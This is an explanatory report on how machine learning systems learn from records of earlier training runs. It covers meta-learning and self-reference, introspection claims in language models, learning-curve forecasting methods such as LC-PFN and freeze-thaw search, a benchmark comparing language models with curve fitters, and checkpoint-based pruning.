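# Learning from earlier training runs: self-referential and introspective learning in machine learning

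## What it means to learn from earlier training runs

Machine learning systems learn from data such as labelled photographs, text or recorded games. Training also produces records: the chosen settings, the error at each stage, intermediate copies of the model and the final score. Since the late 1980s, researchers have designed systems that learn from these records as well as from the data. This work goes by several names, including meta-learning (or "learning to learn"), distillation, weight space learning, self-improvement and introspective learning. Across all of it, researchers disagree about whether records of past training give a learner anything it cannot get from the data and the current model.

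### Training and what it leaves behind

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image enters as a list of numbers, each layer combines those numbers with its weights, and the last layer gives an output, for instance a probability for every possible label. The values of the internal units for that input form its feature map (many papers say "activations"). A different image gives a different feature map, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the network further.

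Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. In practice each step uses only a small batch of the data, and a random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the batches.

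A run is one training of one model from start to finish, often over many thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run. The weight history is the series of values the weights take over the whole run, and the loss curve is a plot of the loss against the number of steps. The run record is whatever people keep of all this, together with the settings and the code, and it is often very little. Classical optimisation methods keep only the last set of weights or an average of the weights from different steps, which *Nonlinear Acceleration of Momentum and Primal-Dual Algorithms* (2018) describes as "throwing away all the information contained in the converging sequence".

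### A run as a training example

In supervised learning an example is a pair $(x, y)$, such as an image and its label. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write the task as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(D; \theta, \omega)$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs and $\omega$ collects the assumptions about how to learn, such as the choice of optimiser and the form of the network. By convention $\omega$ is fixed in advance and every new problem starts from scratch.

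Representation learning still uses pieces of data as its examples, but it learns features of the input $x$ that make later tasks easier, and it often doesn't need labels.

A system that learns across runs uses a whole run record $r$ as its example. The target is either a fact about a run, such as how low the error will go or which setting mattered most, or a change to a run, such as better starting weights or a different next step. In the version Hospedales and colleagues describe, each example consists of the learning algorithm, the trained model and its performance. The trained weights alone can also be the example. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that weights, unlike ordinary features, "describe the learners of data".

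Two studies used experiments from OpenML, a public repository of machine learning experiments, to find which of an algorithm's settings matter most. Vanschoren (2018), in *Meta-Learning*, reports that van Rijn and Hutter analyzed 250,000 experiments with three algorithms on 100 datasets, looking for the settings that explain most of the variation in performance. Probst and colleagues used about 500,000 experiments with six algorithms on 38 datasets, and defined a setting's importance as the improvement that tuning it brings over a good default. The two definitions can disagree, because a setting may cause large swings in performance and still have one value that works well on nearly every dataset. Experiments on a single dataset could not show that such a value exists.

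Run records are awkward to use as examples, though. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, rearranges the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. Han and colleagues describe how methods that compare separately trained networks have to allow for this symmetry. A weight history from a single run mostly avoids this problem because the units keep their places from one step to the next.

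The runs must also differ in ways that matter. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises an existing collection of image classifiers because its runs differ only in their random seed, although it has a checkpoint for every epoch (one pass through the data). A predictor trained on such a collection models seed noise.

### The inner loop, the outer loop and the update rule

Meta-learning organises this in two loops. The inner loop trains a model on one task, and the outer loop improves how the inner loop trains. With $M$ tasks, each split into training and validation data, Hospedales and colleagues write

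$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega \sum_{i=1}^{M} L^{meta}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega), \omega, D_i^{val}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta L^{task}\big(\theta, \omega, D_i^{train}\big)$$

The second line, the inner loop, is an ordinary training run. The first line adjusts $\omega$ using the results of many such runs, and $\omega$ stays fixed during each one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the learning rate and the starting weights among the usual contents of $\omega$; others have included a regularisation strength or a whole loss function. The runs usually cover several tasks, but a researcher can also split a single dataset in different ways and run several episodes on it.

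The outer loop can also reach inside the gradient step. Replace the fixed formula by an update rule $U$ with parameters $\phi$ of its own:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U_\phi(\theta_t, g_t, h_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient and $h_t$ is whatever the rule retains from earlier in the run. In plain gradient descent, $\phi$ is the step size and $h_t$ is empty. Meta-training adjusts $\phi$ over many inner runs.

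Some definitions of the update rule include the system's whole history. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) define an operator that takes all earlier versions of a system and a learning signal from its latest behaviour, and returns the next version. The history has the modest role of allowing validation and a return to an earlier checkpoint when an update makes things worse. A definition can therefore include the history without requiring that anything be learned from it.

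Standard optimisers already keep an $h_t$. Momentum replaces the gradient by a running average,

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t$$

and with $\beta = 0.9$ a gradient from ten steps ago still counts about a third as much as the newest one. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps a second running average, of squared gradients, and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats both averages as memories that compress the past gradients of the run. Learning from a run's own history is therefore routine in this weak sense. What momentum and Adam lack is the outer loop: a person usually sets $\beta$ by hand, and nothing passes from one run to the next.

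### Three questions that sort the cases

The systems in this field differ so much that the common name helps little. These questions separate them:

- What part of the record does the system read? It may read settings and scores, loss curves, gradients, weights, feature maps or outputs.
- Whose run was it? It may be the run in progress, an earlier run of the same model, or a stranger's.
- What changes as a result? It may be the next step, the weights, the settings of a future run, the update rule, or only a forecast.

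The answers can be combined freely. An "introspection network" from 2017 uses weight histories from finished runs to change the weights of a run in progress. In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher, which may be an earlier version of itself. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) is at the far end of the second question. It describes a model trained on the weights of arbitrary networks from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. This model often did better than models trained on collections that researchers had built for the purpose. *Regularized Nonlinear Acceleration* (2016) describes a method close to momentum, which estimates where a run is heading from the successive weights it has produced.

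| Case | What it reads | Whose run | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum and Adam | averages of past gradients | the run in progress | the next step |
| *Regularized Nonlinear Acceleration* | successive weights | the run in progress | the estimate of the best weights |
| OpenML studies in Vanschoren | settings and final scores | finished runs on many datasets | the settings of future runs |
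| *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* | final weights | strangers' finished runs | a separate model that reads weights |

Whether an earlier run was the learner's own or another learner's matters most for the evidence it provides. The learner's current weights may already summarize its own past, while another learner's run may have used data it has never had.

### Self-reference and the boundary of the system

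In the strict sense, a system is self-referential when it reads and changes the same learner. Hospedales and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work on networks that take their own weights as input and predict updates for them. Schmidhuber's later introspective network, which can read and rewrite its own weights, also fits this definition. The OpenML studies do not, because in them one program reads the scores of others.

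Many authors use "self-referential" more loosely. Ren and colleagues include two modes. In the first, an agent directly edits its own prompts, memory or tools. In the second, it only generates examples and judgements, which an external optimiser uses to produce new weights. Whether the second mode is self-referential depends on whether the optimiser counts as part of the system.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes the system's boundary explicit. In gradient descent, if the system is the model alone, something outside it changes its weights, so it does not modify itself. If the system includes the optimiser, it does modify itself, but blindly, since no part of it represents the update rule or the fact that an update is happening. Widening the boundary changes the object of study but gives the original model no new ability.

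Koch also distinguishes a designer's access to a system from the system's access to itself. An engineer can open the configuration file, read every weight and rewrite the loss function even if the model has no representation of any of it. In Koch's terms, a change is reflexive only if the system internally represents what it is modifying, or how, and that representation plays a causal part in the change. Neither a researcher's probe of the network nor a fluent verbal report establishes this.

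The two kinds of access can easily become hard to tell apart, as they did in EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980. EURISKO stored its problem-solving heuristics as pieces of code that it could edit and test, which in principle is strict self-reference. But Ren and colleagues recount Schmidhuber's criticism that the program depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive heuristics by hand, so much of the evaluation happened outside the machine.

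### The uses of "introspective learning"

"Introspective learning" sounds closest to the subject of this report, but it is the least settled term. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, found "no clear definition of introspective learning" and defined it as learning with explanations created from the model itself. Their explanations are saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that count towards a given class. Each training example becomes a triplet $(x, x^*, y)$, with the maps as $x^*$. After a warm-up on ordinary labels, the method gives the true class a target of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes according to how closely their maps resemble the map of the true class. For a picture of a cat, "dog" gets a larger share if its map marks the same parts of the picture as the map for "cat".

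*Introspective Learning* (2022) uses the same words for something a trained network does when it makes a decision. The network picks a label, derives further features from questions of the form "why this label and not that one?", and predicts again from those features. This doesn't involve any earlier run. *Position* (2026), a paper on conversational agents, uses "introspection" to mean that an agent turns sparse events into a narrated experience and learns from the narration. It predicts that such agents need fewer trials where rewards are rare, and says this would be refuted if a control agent that learns directly from observations converged just as fast.

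For language models, the argument is mostly about self-reports. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They count a model as introspecting when it infers its own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its text is) from text it has just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) rejects this example because an outsider could prompt the model, read the text and draw the same inference just as easily. This stricter test is more useful here because a system passes it only by having something that another reader of the same record lacks.

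Experiments have not given the word "introspection" a single meaning. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen3-8B, after being fine-tuned to begin its answers with arbitrary words, could say what its first word was likely to be, although its training had included no such questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two introspective behaviours in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive to interference at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, while another was most sensitive at an earlier layer, so the word probably covers more than one mechanism even within one model.

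### One weight, worked by hand

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show when a history helps. Let the loss be $(w-2)^2/2$. The gradient is then $w-2$, and the best value of the weight is 2. Start at 0 with a step size of 0.5:

| Step | Weight | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | -1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | -0.5 | 0.125 |

The distance to the optimum halves at every step. Someone who has only the three weights, and knows only that the distance shrinks by some constant factor, can write $(w_1 - w^*)^2 = (w_0 - w^*)(w_2 - w^*)$ and solve for the optimum $w^*$:

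$$w^* = \frac{w_0 w_2 - w_1^2}{w_0 + w_2 - 2w_1} = \frac{0 \times 1.5 - 1}{0 + 1.5 - 2} = 2$$

This is Aitken's formula, from the 1920s. It gives the exact answer while the run is still at 1.5, without using data, a loss or a gradient.

The present state gives the same answer without any history. At $w = 1.5$ the gradient is -0.5, and the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes with $w$, is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and subtracting the result from $w$ gives the answer: $1.5 - (-0.5)/1 = 2$.

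The agreement follows from the shape of the loss. The weight moved by 1 and then by 0.5, a ratio of 0.5. For a loss of this shape, the ratio equals one minus the step size times the curvature, so the curvature must be 1. The history provided an indirect measurement of the curvature, which could also be measured directly at the current point. A good direct measurement makes the history redundant. More generally, in a run with fixed code, the next weights depend on the current weights, the optimiser's stored averages and the next batch of data. An observer with all of these and unlimited computing power could work out the rest of the run without seeing its past.

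Real observers hardly ever compute the full curvature matrix, which has a million times a million entries for a network with a million weights. But training produces the successive weights anyway, and *Regularized Nonlinear Acceleration* makes use of them. It assumes that the steps near the optimum follow an approximately linear pattern, fits that pattern to the recorded weights and extrapolates. According to *Nonlinear Acceleration of Momentum and Primal-Dual Algorithms*, schemes of this kind reach the best possible convergence rate using only the weights from plain gradient descent, without changing the original algorithm.

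They are also fragile. If noise in the last step leaves the weight at 1.45 instead of 1.5, Aitken's formula gives 1.82, an error more than three times the size of the disturbance. Calculating from the present state still gives 2, because the gradient at 1.45 is -0.55 and $1.45 + 0.55 = 2$. Training on small batches produces this sort of noise at every step. A method that uses histories therefore has to beat a current-state baseline, a predictor that is given the present checkpoint and none of its past. The comparison is fair only if that baseline is allowed to measure the checkpoint properly.

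### The objection that records contain nothing new

A more sweeping doubt applies to every kind of record. A run is a computation, and its record $R$ is a function of the data $D$, the code and the random seed. If the code and the seed are independent of the data and of the facts $W$ that the learner is after, the data processing inequality of information theory gives

$$I(W; R) \le I(W; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells about another. No processing of the data can say more about the world than the data did. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise the same difficulty for models that train on their own outputs, and they concede the premise: such training cannot create information that the model lacks. The inequality is a theorem, so any reply has to find the value of run records somewhere else.

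Training a model on its own outputs can save computation later. Huang and colleagues start from the observation that language models often judge answers better than they produce them. Finding the most probable answer is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. In their method, the model generates many answers to each question, keeps the one it rates highest and is trained on the answers it kept, so that it can later produce such answers without the search. In tests on six tasks and seven models, with 50 answers per question, selection alone often beat ordinary word-by-word decoding. On a subset of these tasks and models, training could retain a gain. In its basic form, the method works only if the original model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

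Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that the classical measures are the wrong ones for learners with limited computing power. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from nothing but the rules of its games and a short training algorithm, and by the classical accounts its large and superhuman network contains almost no information. Their alternative looks for the program $P$, among those that run within a time limit $T$, that describes the data $X$ most briefly:

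$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\; |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P(X)]$$

The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that a bounded learner can extract. The second term is what remains random to that learner. Computation can increase either one. A pseudorandom generator turns a short key into a long string that, for any learner with realistic limits, is nearly all noise and has almost no structure. So a run's record isn't worth reading just because the run took a lot of computing.

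Finzi and colleagues also give a rough estimate of epiplexity, the area under the loss curve and above its final value. By this estimate, the full loss curve contains information about the data that the final loss does not. They add that epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. The natural way to check a claim of saved computation is to compare the method with another method given the same total compute, including the compute used for the earlier runs. If many later learners use the record of those runs, that compute can be divided among them.

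The inequality does not limit records from other tasks, for a different reason: it only compares a record with the data behind that record. When the earlier runs used other datasets, their records can easily contain something that the new dataset lacks, such as which learning rates tend to fail. The old datasets themselves would provide as much information, but somebody would have to repeat the runs to extract it, so the advantage is again one of computation. It also depends on the tasks having something in common. Vanschoren states that earlier experience will not help when the new task is unrelated to the old ones or is random noise.

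The remaining reply is that a record can supply a bias, in the technical sense of a preference among solutions that fit the data about equally well. A finite dataset leaves many such solutions, and a record may steer training towards the better ones without adding information about the world. The self-explanations of Gu and colleagues are a clear example because they use neither human knowledge nor a stronger model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a 14-layer network reached 90.26% accuracy with ordinary labels and 91.21% with targets from its own explanations. Label smoothing, a cruder bias that spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes and uses no explanations, reached 90.52%. Label smoothing therefore achieved roughly a quarter of the gain, and only the rest can be credited to the network's explanations. This split is approximate because the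 figures are averages of five trials on a small network.

A bias from past runs can also do harm. Hospedales and colleagues describe meta-overfitting, which is relatively common when the outer loop has trained on only a few tasks. The learned $\omega$ restricts new models too tightly to the solutions of the old tasks, so they perform worse on a new task that needs a different solution.

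## Predicting how a run will end from earlier runs

Training a neural network requires choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size, and the usual way to compare two choices is to train the network with each. In deep learning, the computing budget often covers only a few complete runs. Even a rough forecast of the final score saves computing time, because researchers who can tell at 20% of a run that it will end badly can stop it and use the other 80% of the time for something better.

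Successive halving, a popular method, stops weak runs early without explicitly forecasting their results. It starts many runs, drops the worse half after a short period, doubles the training time of the others, and repeats until one run remains. The method assumes that runs that lead early also lead at the end, so their loss or accuracy curves rarely cross. When curves do cross, it can drop the run that would have finished best. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) is a database of curves that plot performance against the amount of training data. In its experiments, successive halving chose worse models where crossings were common, probably because it dropped the better learners in the earliest rounds, when budgets were smallest.

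### Fitting a formula to the start of a curve

The simplest explicit forecast assumes that the curve has a known shape. Training losses often fall roughly as a power law,

$$L(s) = a + b\,s^{-c}$$

where $s$ is the number of steps, $a$ is the level at which the loss flattens out, and $b$ and $c$ set the size and speed of the fall. Suppose a run has losses of 4, 3 and 2.5 after 100, 400 and 1,600 steps. The formula fits exactly if $a = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, because the distance to 2 then halves with every fourfold increase in steps. At step 8,000 the predicted loss is 2.22. This is Aitken's formula again, applied to losses instead of weights, and noise in the last reading upsets it in the same way.

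Domhan and colleagues responded to this uncertainty in 2015 by predicting a distribution of possible endings. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. The method mixes 11 growth formulas and uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling technique, to collect many mixtures that fit the observed start of the run. From these it computes the probability that the run will overtake the best model found so far. The run stops if this probability does not exceed 5% at any later point. In a later test with the 2015 sampling settings, one such forecast took 54 seconds, which is slow for a check that someone may want to make after every epoch.

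### Freezing and thawing runs

Domhan's rule judges one run at a time, and a stopped run is gone. Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimisation, which Swersky and colleagues proposed in 2014, keeps every run available. Its aim, as *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) defines it, is the best performance that any run reaches within a fixed total budget. Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the procedure:

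1. Train one randomly chosen setting for one step, for example an epoch, and record its score.
2. Fit a statistical model to all the partial curves collected so far. For every setting, including those nobody has tried, it predicts how the score would develop and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Use a selection rule to pick the setting most worth a further step, weighing likely improvement against the value of exploring.
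4. Load that run's checkpoint (or start the run if it is new), train it for one step, save it again and go back to the second step.

Each forecast uses the partial curves from all the runs, so one run's progress changes the forecast for others with similar settings. Swersky and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar outcomes, and assumed that curves decay exponentially. Later versions replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks but still had to refit them after every step.

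### Networks trained on synthetic curves

A prior-fitted network does the expensive work once, in advance. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its training examples come from a random generator. In each example the network sees one part and has to predict the rest. For a curve $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a later time $t$, it minimises

$$-\log q(y_t \mid t, y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

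averaged over the generated curves. The best possible $q$ is the exact Bayesian prediction for curves from that generator. After training, a forecast takes a single pass through the network, and its weights stay the same.

Adriaensen and colleagues built the first such network for learning curves, LC-PFN. Their generator mixes three growth formulas with random weights and parameters, then adds a little noise. It rejects curves that leave the range from 0 to 1 or end lower than they began. The largest version trained on ten million of these curves in about eight hours. On new synthetic curves, it took 0.05 seconds per forecast, while the best sampling configuration took 103 seconds and gave the true continuations a lower probability.

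The researchers then tested LC-PFN on 20,000 real curves and used it with Domhan's rule to stop runs early on 53 tasks, with a budget of 20 full runs per task. On 45 tasks, the search found good models two to six times faster than a search that finished every run. It failed on the three tasks from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image classifiers. The curves there have an inflection point, a shape the generator does not produce.

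FT-PFN, by Rakotoarison and colleagues, extends the idea to freeze-thaw search. Each synthetic example is a set of runs on one imaginary task. A small network with random weights maps each hyperparameter setting to the parameters of a curve, so similar settings get similar curves. Each new task uses a new random network. During a real search, FT-PFN takes the partial curves observed so far as input. With 1,800 observed points, it made its forecasts in 1.7 seconds, while two earlier forecasters needed 73 and 166 seconds because they had to refit.

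In searches limited to 1,000 steps (equivalent to 20 full runs on two of the three benchmarks), FT-PFN with a new selection rule beat earlier freeze-thaw methods on two benchmarks and came close on the third. All the freeze-thaw methods did better than random search and two relatives of successive halving. FT-PFN's results depended on the selection rule as well as the forecasts. With the earlier methods' selection rules, it gave some of the worst results in the study. Hiding the hyperparameters from FT-PFN made its forecasts clearly worse on one benchmark and slightly better on another, so the invented link between hyperparameters and curves did not always match the real one.

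Both networks train on curves generated from formulas that people chose to express their expectations, not on real runs. Once trained, they forecast quickly from the run in progress, and FT-PFN also uses the other runs of the same search. Other predictors learn from the logs of real past runs. NCPL takes a run's numeric settings and predicts a correction to a scaling law, a formula for the final loss based on the size of the model and the dataset. NeuNeu predicts a language model's accuracy on later tasks from signals logged during training. Such predictors can learn effects that no general formula for curves includes, such as how a particular learning rate affects a particular kind of model, but their accuracy depends on how closely the logged runs resemble the new one.

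### The Tea Leaves benchmark

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared both kinds of predictor with general-purpose language models. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 real, public language-model training runs. It includes 150 runs each of pretraining (the first, general training on text), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) and reinforcement learning, where the curve shows a reward more often than a loss. The other 232 are community runs, which individuals and groups uploaded to Hugging Face.

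Each forecaster is given the first 20% of the curve and predicts the curve's value at eight later points, from 30% of the planned length to the end. Language models also receive the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code. The study covers 11 language models and eight baselines, including a power-law fit, LC-PFN, FT-PFN, and adapted versions of NCPL and NeuNeu.

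Losses and rewards have different scales, so Zhao and colleagues compare every forecast with the last-value baseline, which repeats the final observed value. If a forecast is off by 0.068 on average and the last value is off by 0.20, the error ratio is $0.068/0.20 = 0.34$ and the skill score is

$$S = 1 - 0.34 = 0.66$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, the last value scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Skill is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios, so a halved error on one run cancels a doubled error on another. For example, two runs with ratios of 0.25 and 1.5 have a geometric mean of 0.61, which gives a skill of 0.39.

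| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reinforcement learning | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NCPL, retrained | 0.28 | -0.05 | -0.17 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

On loss curves, the language models' lead over LC-PFN, the best curve fitter, is within the statistical uncertainty. The power-law fit scored 0.44. Given only the curve, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.71, higher than with the full information and clearly ahead of LC-PFN, so the text about the experiment does not explain why the language models were competitive.

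The text can still greatly improve the prediction for a single run. One small model's loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first fifth of training and ended at 5.14. Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98. Its average error over the eight points was 0.045 when it had the settings, description and code, but 0.58 when it had only the curve. The text helped mostly on runs whose learning rate was still warming up for much of the observed part, because the early curve is a poor predictor of the final loss in those runs.

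The advantage is much clearer in reinforcement learning, where the curves are noisy and most methods barely improve on the last value. Reading the description and code raised Claude Opus 5's score from 0.33 to 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning losses but scored -0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it kept predicting improvements that didn't happen. These scores leave out 17 of the 150 runs, whose logged values never changed after the 20% mark. The last value was exactly right for those runs, so excluding them somewhat understates how good that simple forecast is.

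Every method lost most of its skill on community runs, seemingly mainly because the logs are sparse and noisy. A typical window covering 2% of a run contains 7 measurements in a community log, compared with 59 in the other sets. Zhao and colleagues thinned the well-kept logs to the same density, added similar noise, and then fitted the best smooth curve with full hindsight. This reproduced 95% of the gap between well-kept and community logs in how closely a smooth curve can fit them. Removing or adding details in the descriptions made almost no difference.

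### What the records of other runs add

NCPL's low score in the table is only weak evidence that real past runs are of little use, because Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the predictor to a new task and removed from its training data every run from the same sweep as a test run. A sweep is a set of runs that vary a few settings of one experiment. With those runs included, NCPL's skill on loss curves rose from 0.28 to 0.79. An even simpler method, which averages the continuations of the five training runs with the most similar beginnings, improved from 0.57 to 0.85. Records of runs from the same sweep are therefore very informative, although a forecaster that has them is mostly filling in gaps within a known experiment.

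Less closely related runs also help. Zhao and colleagues stored 1,726 past runs in a database. For each of 123 loss-curve questions, they added to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings, again excluding runs from the same sweep. This reduced the error by 39%. Three randomly chosen runs reduced it by only about 3%, which could be due to chance. With a database of 17 runs, the reduction was 10%, but that estimate is uncertain. On 11 to 16% of the questions, though, the retrieved runs more than doubled the error.

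Most of this benefit does not require a language model. When FT-PFN received the same three neighbours and an explicit encoding of the settings, it reached a skill of 0.82, against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol with retrieval. Letting the language models run Python and search the literature as agents helped much less than giving them past runs. It cost up to 18 times as much per question and raised skill by at most 0.11. The past runs contained information that the models could not get from the start of the new curve, even with more computation. In the full database, 93% of the retrieved runs came from the same project as the question, so the result applies best to a laboratory that keeps its own logs.

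Another way to use old runs is to train on them. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on 918 logged runs, which took just over an hour on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 0.69 on pretraining runs and 0.61 on fine-tuning runs, about level with Claude Opus 5. About half of the 918 runs were indirectly linked to a test run through names or project families, so a cleaner test is a set of 129 runs that new owners created after the training. On that set, the fine-tuned model scored 0.72, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74, and LC-PFN scored 0.64. An ordinary regression method built from decision trees, also trained on past runs, scored highest at 0.76.

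The same recipe failed on reinforcement learning runs. None of these small models predicted the final value better than simply using the last value. For a nine-billion-parameter version that read only curves and settings, skill fell from -0.08 to -0.64 as the collection grew from 918 to 8,727 runs. Most of the added runs were from pretraining. A later model with a rebuilt training set reached 0.22 on reinforcement learning runs in a separate development set, so models can learn something about rewards from public logs, but much less than about losses.

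### Failing runs and the choice of which to continue

A forecast of a run's average course may not reveal a coming collapse. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 runs that failed, for instance through a sudden jump in loss or a fall in reward, and matched each with two healthy runs. When the failure was 2% of the planned run length away, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one about three times in four. At 10%, they did so between 61% and 67% of the time. LC-PFN and NCPL did no better than chance at either point.

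In a more realistic test, monitors checked each run at up to four points and could raise one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best monitor, a set of decision trees using statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures, and the language models caught 22 to 36%. A threshold on one logged quantity caught about half, but the researchers had also used that quantity to define 38 of the failures. The decision trees saved an average of 20% of a run's budget per failed run and lost an average of 17% per healthy run to false alarms. Over the 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, they saved about 20 full runs and lost about 34.

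Two pilot studies examined the decision that forecasts are supposed to improve. In one, Zhao and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times, varying the learning rate, the length of the final cooldown and the random seed. In half of the runs, a code change froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. Forecasters saw only that first 20%, so the early curves could not show the change's effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the better run in all 36 pairs where only one run had the change. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was correct 46% of the time.

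A rule that rejects every run with the described change also gets all 36 pairs right, so a perfect score requires only knowing that this change is harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol did predict the size of the damage fairly well, estimating that loss would increase by 0.098 when the measured increase was 0.116. Predicting the size of the damage is close to the separate task of predicting an experiment's effect before it runs.

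The other pilot replayed finished sweeps. After 20% of each run, a forecaster chose which runs to continue. For a sweep of $n$ runs of which $m$ continue, the cost as a share of training everything is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}$$

so continuing one run out of eight costs 30%. On ten pretraining sweeps from two projects, GPT-5.6 Sol could continue a single run per sweep and end, on average, within 1% of the sweep's range from the best final loss. Keeping the current leaders required a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other to do as well, so the forecasts saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the budget.

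On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, using the forecasts to choose which runs to continue did no better than keeping the current leaders. When a quarter of the runs continued, the forecast-based choice was better in 26 comparisons, equal in 366 and worse in 141, across all the main language models and groups of runs. A forecaster can have a high skill score and still be of no use for this decision, because a small error can reverse the order of two closely matched runs. An error shared by all the runs in a sweep lowers the score but doesn't change their order.

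### Forecasting from saved weights

The methods so far use a run's curve and, in some cases, its settings, but a checkpoint contains far more numbers than these. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues showed that simple statistics of each layer's weights can predict a trained network's current accuracy without running it on any data. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, November 2026) uses checkpoints to predict how accurate a network will become.

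Their method starts with a population of partly trained networks. Every five epochs, a predictor estimates each network's final accuracy, and only the top 10% to 90%, depending on the experiment, continue training. The predictor is trained beforehand on completed runs from the same population and stays fixed during pruning. The study replays recorded runs from nine collections of image classifiers, so the final accuracy of the discarded networks is known. The main measure is the gap in final accuracy between the best network in the original population and the best survivor.

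In six collections of small convolutional networks, ranking the networks by current accuracy left a gap of 0.5 percentage points, and no predictor improved on this by more than 0.13 points. The other three collections contain ResNet-18 networks (a standard image classifier) of different widths, and vision transformers. Their final accuracies vary much more, and early rankings can be misleading. In one of these collections, agreement with the final ranking fell between epoch 10 and epoch 50 of 100 before it recovered.

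| Ranking rule in the three varied collections | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.4 |
| Formula fitted to the run's own curve | 6.9 |
| Decision trees trained on past accuracy and loss curves | 0.51 |
| Decision trees trained on past weight statistics | 0.18 |
| Decision trees trained on both | 0.17 |

Extrapolating each run's own curve was slightly worse than not forecasting at all. A predictor trained on completed runs from the same population, without access to weights, closed more than 90% of the gap. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing how similar runs had continued.

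Weight statistics narrowed the remaining gap, but Städeli and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artefact. Where networks differ in width, a predictor can infer the width from the weight statistics, and one given the width directly might do as well. The inputs also combined the current checkpoint with three earlier ones, so the study does not separate the value of a weight history from that of the current state. Forecasts five epochs ahead were more accurate than forecasts of the final value, but they did not reliably improve pruning.

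### When a simple rule is enough

The measured speed-up from forecasting depends on the baseline. Adriaensen and colleagues compared LC-PFN with finishing every run and with stopping runs once they had ceased to improve. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) used a harder baseline, which trains every candidate for the same small number of epochs, then trains the best three fully and keeps the winner. With 200 random settings per search, the paper compared this rule with a version of successive halving, a fitted formula and LC-PFN, each at several levels of strictness. For the same amount of training, the more elaborate methods improved the final model little or not at all. A single epoch was often enough to find settings that ended near the top.

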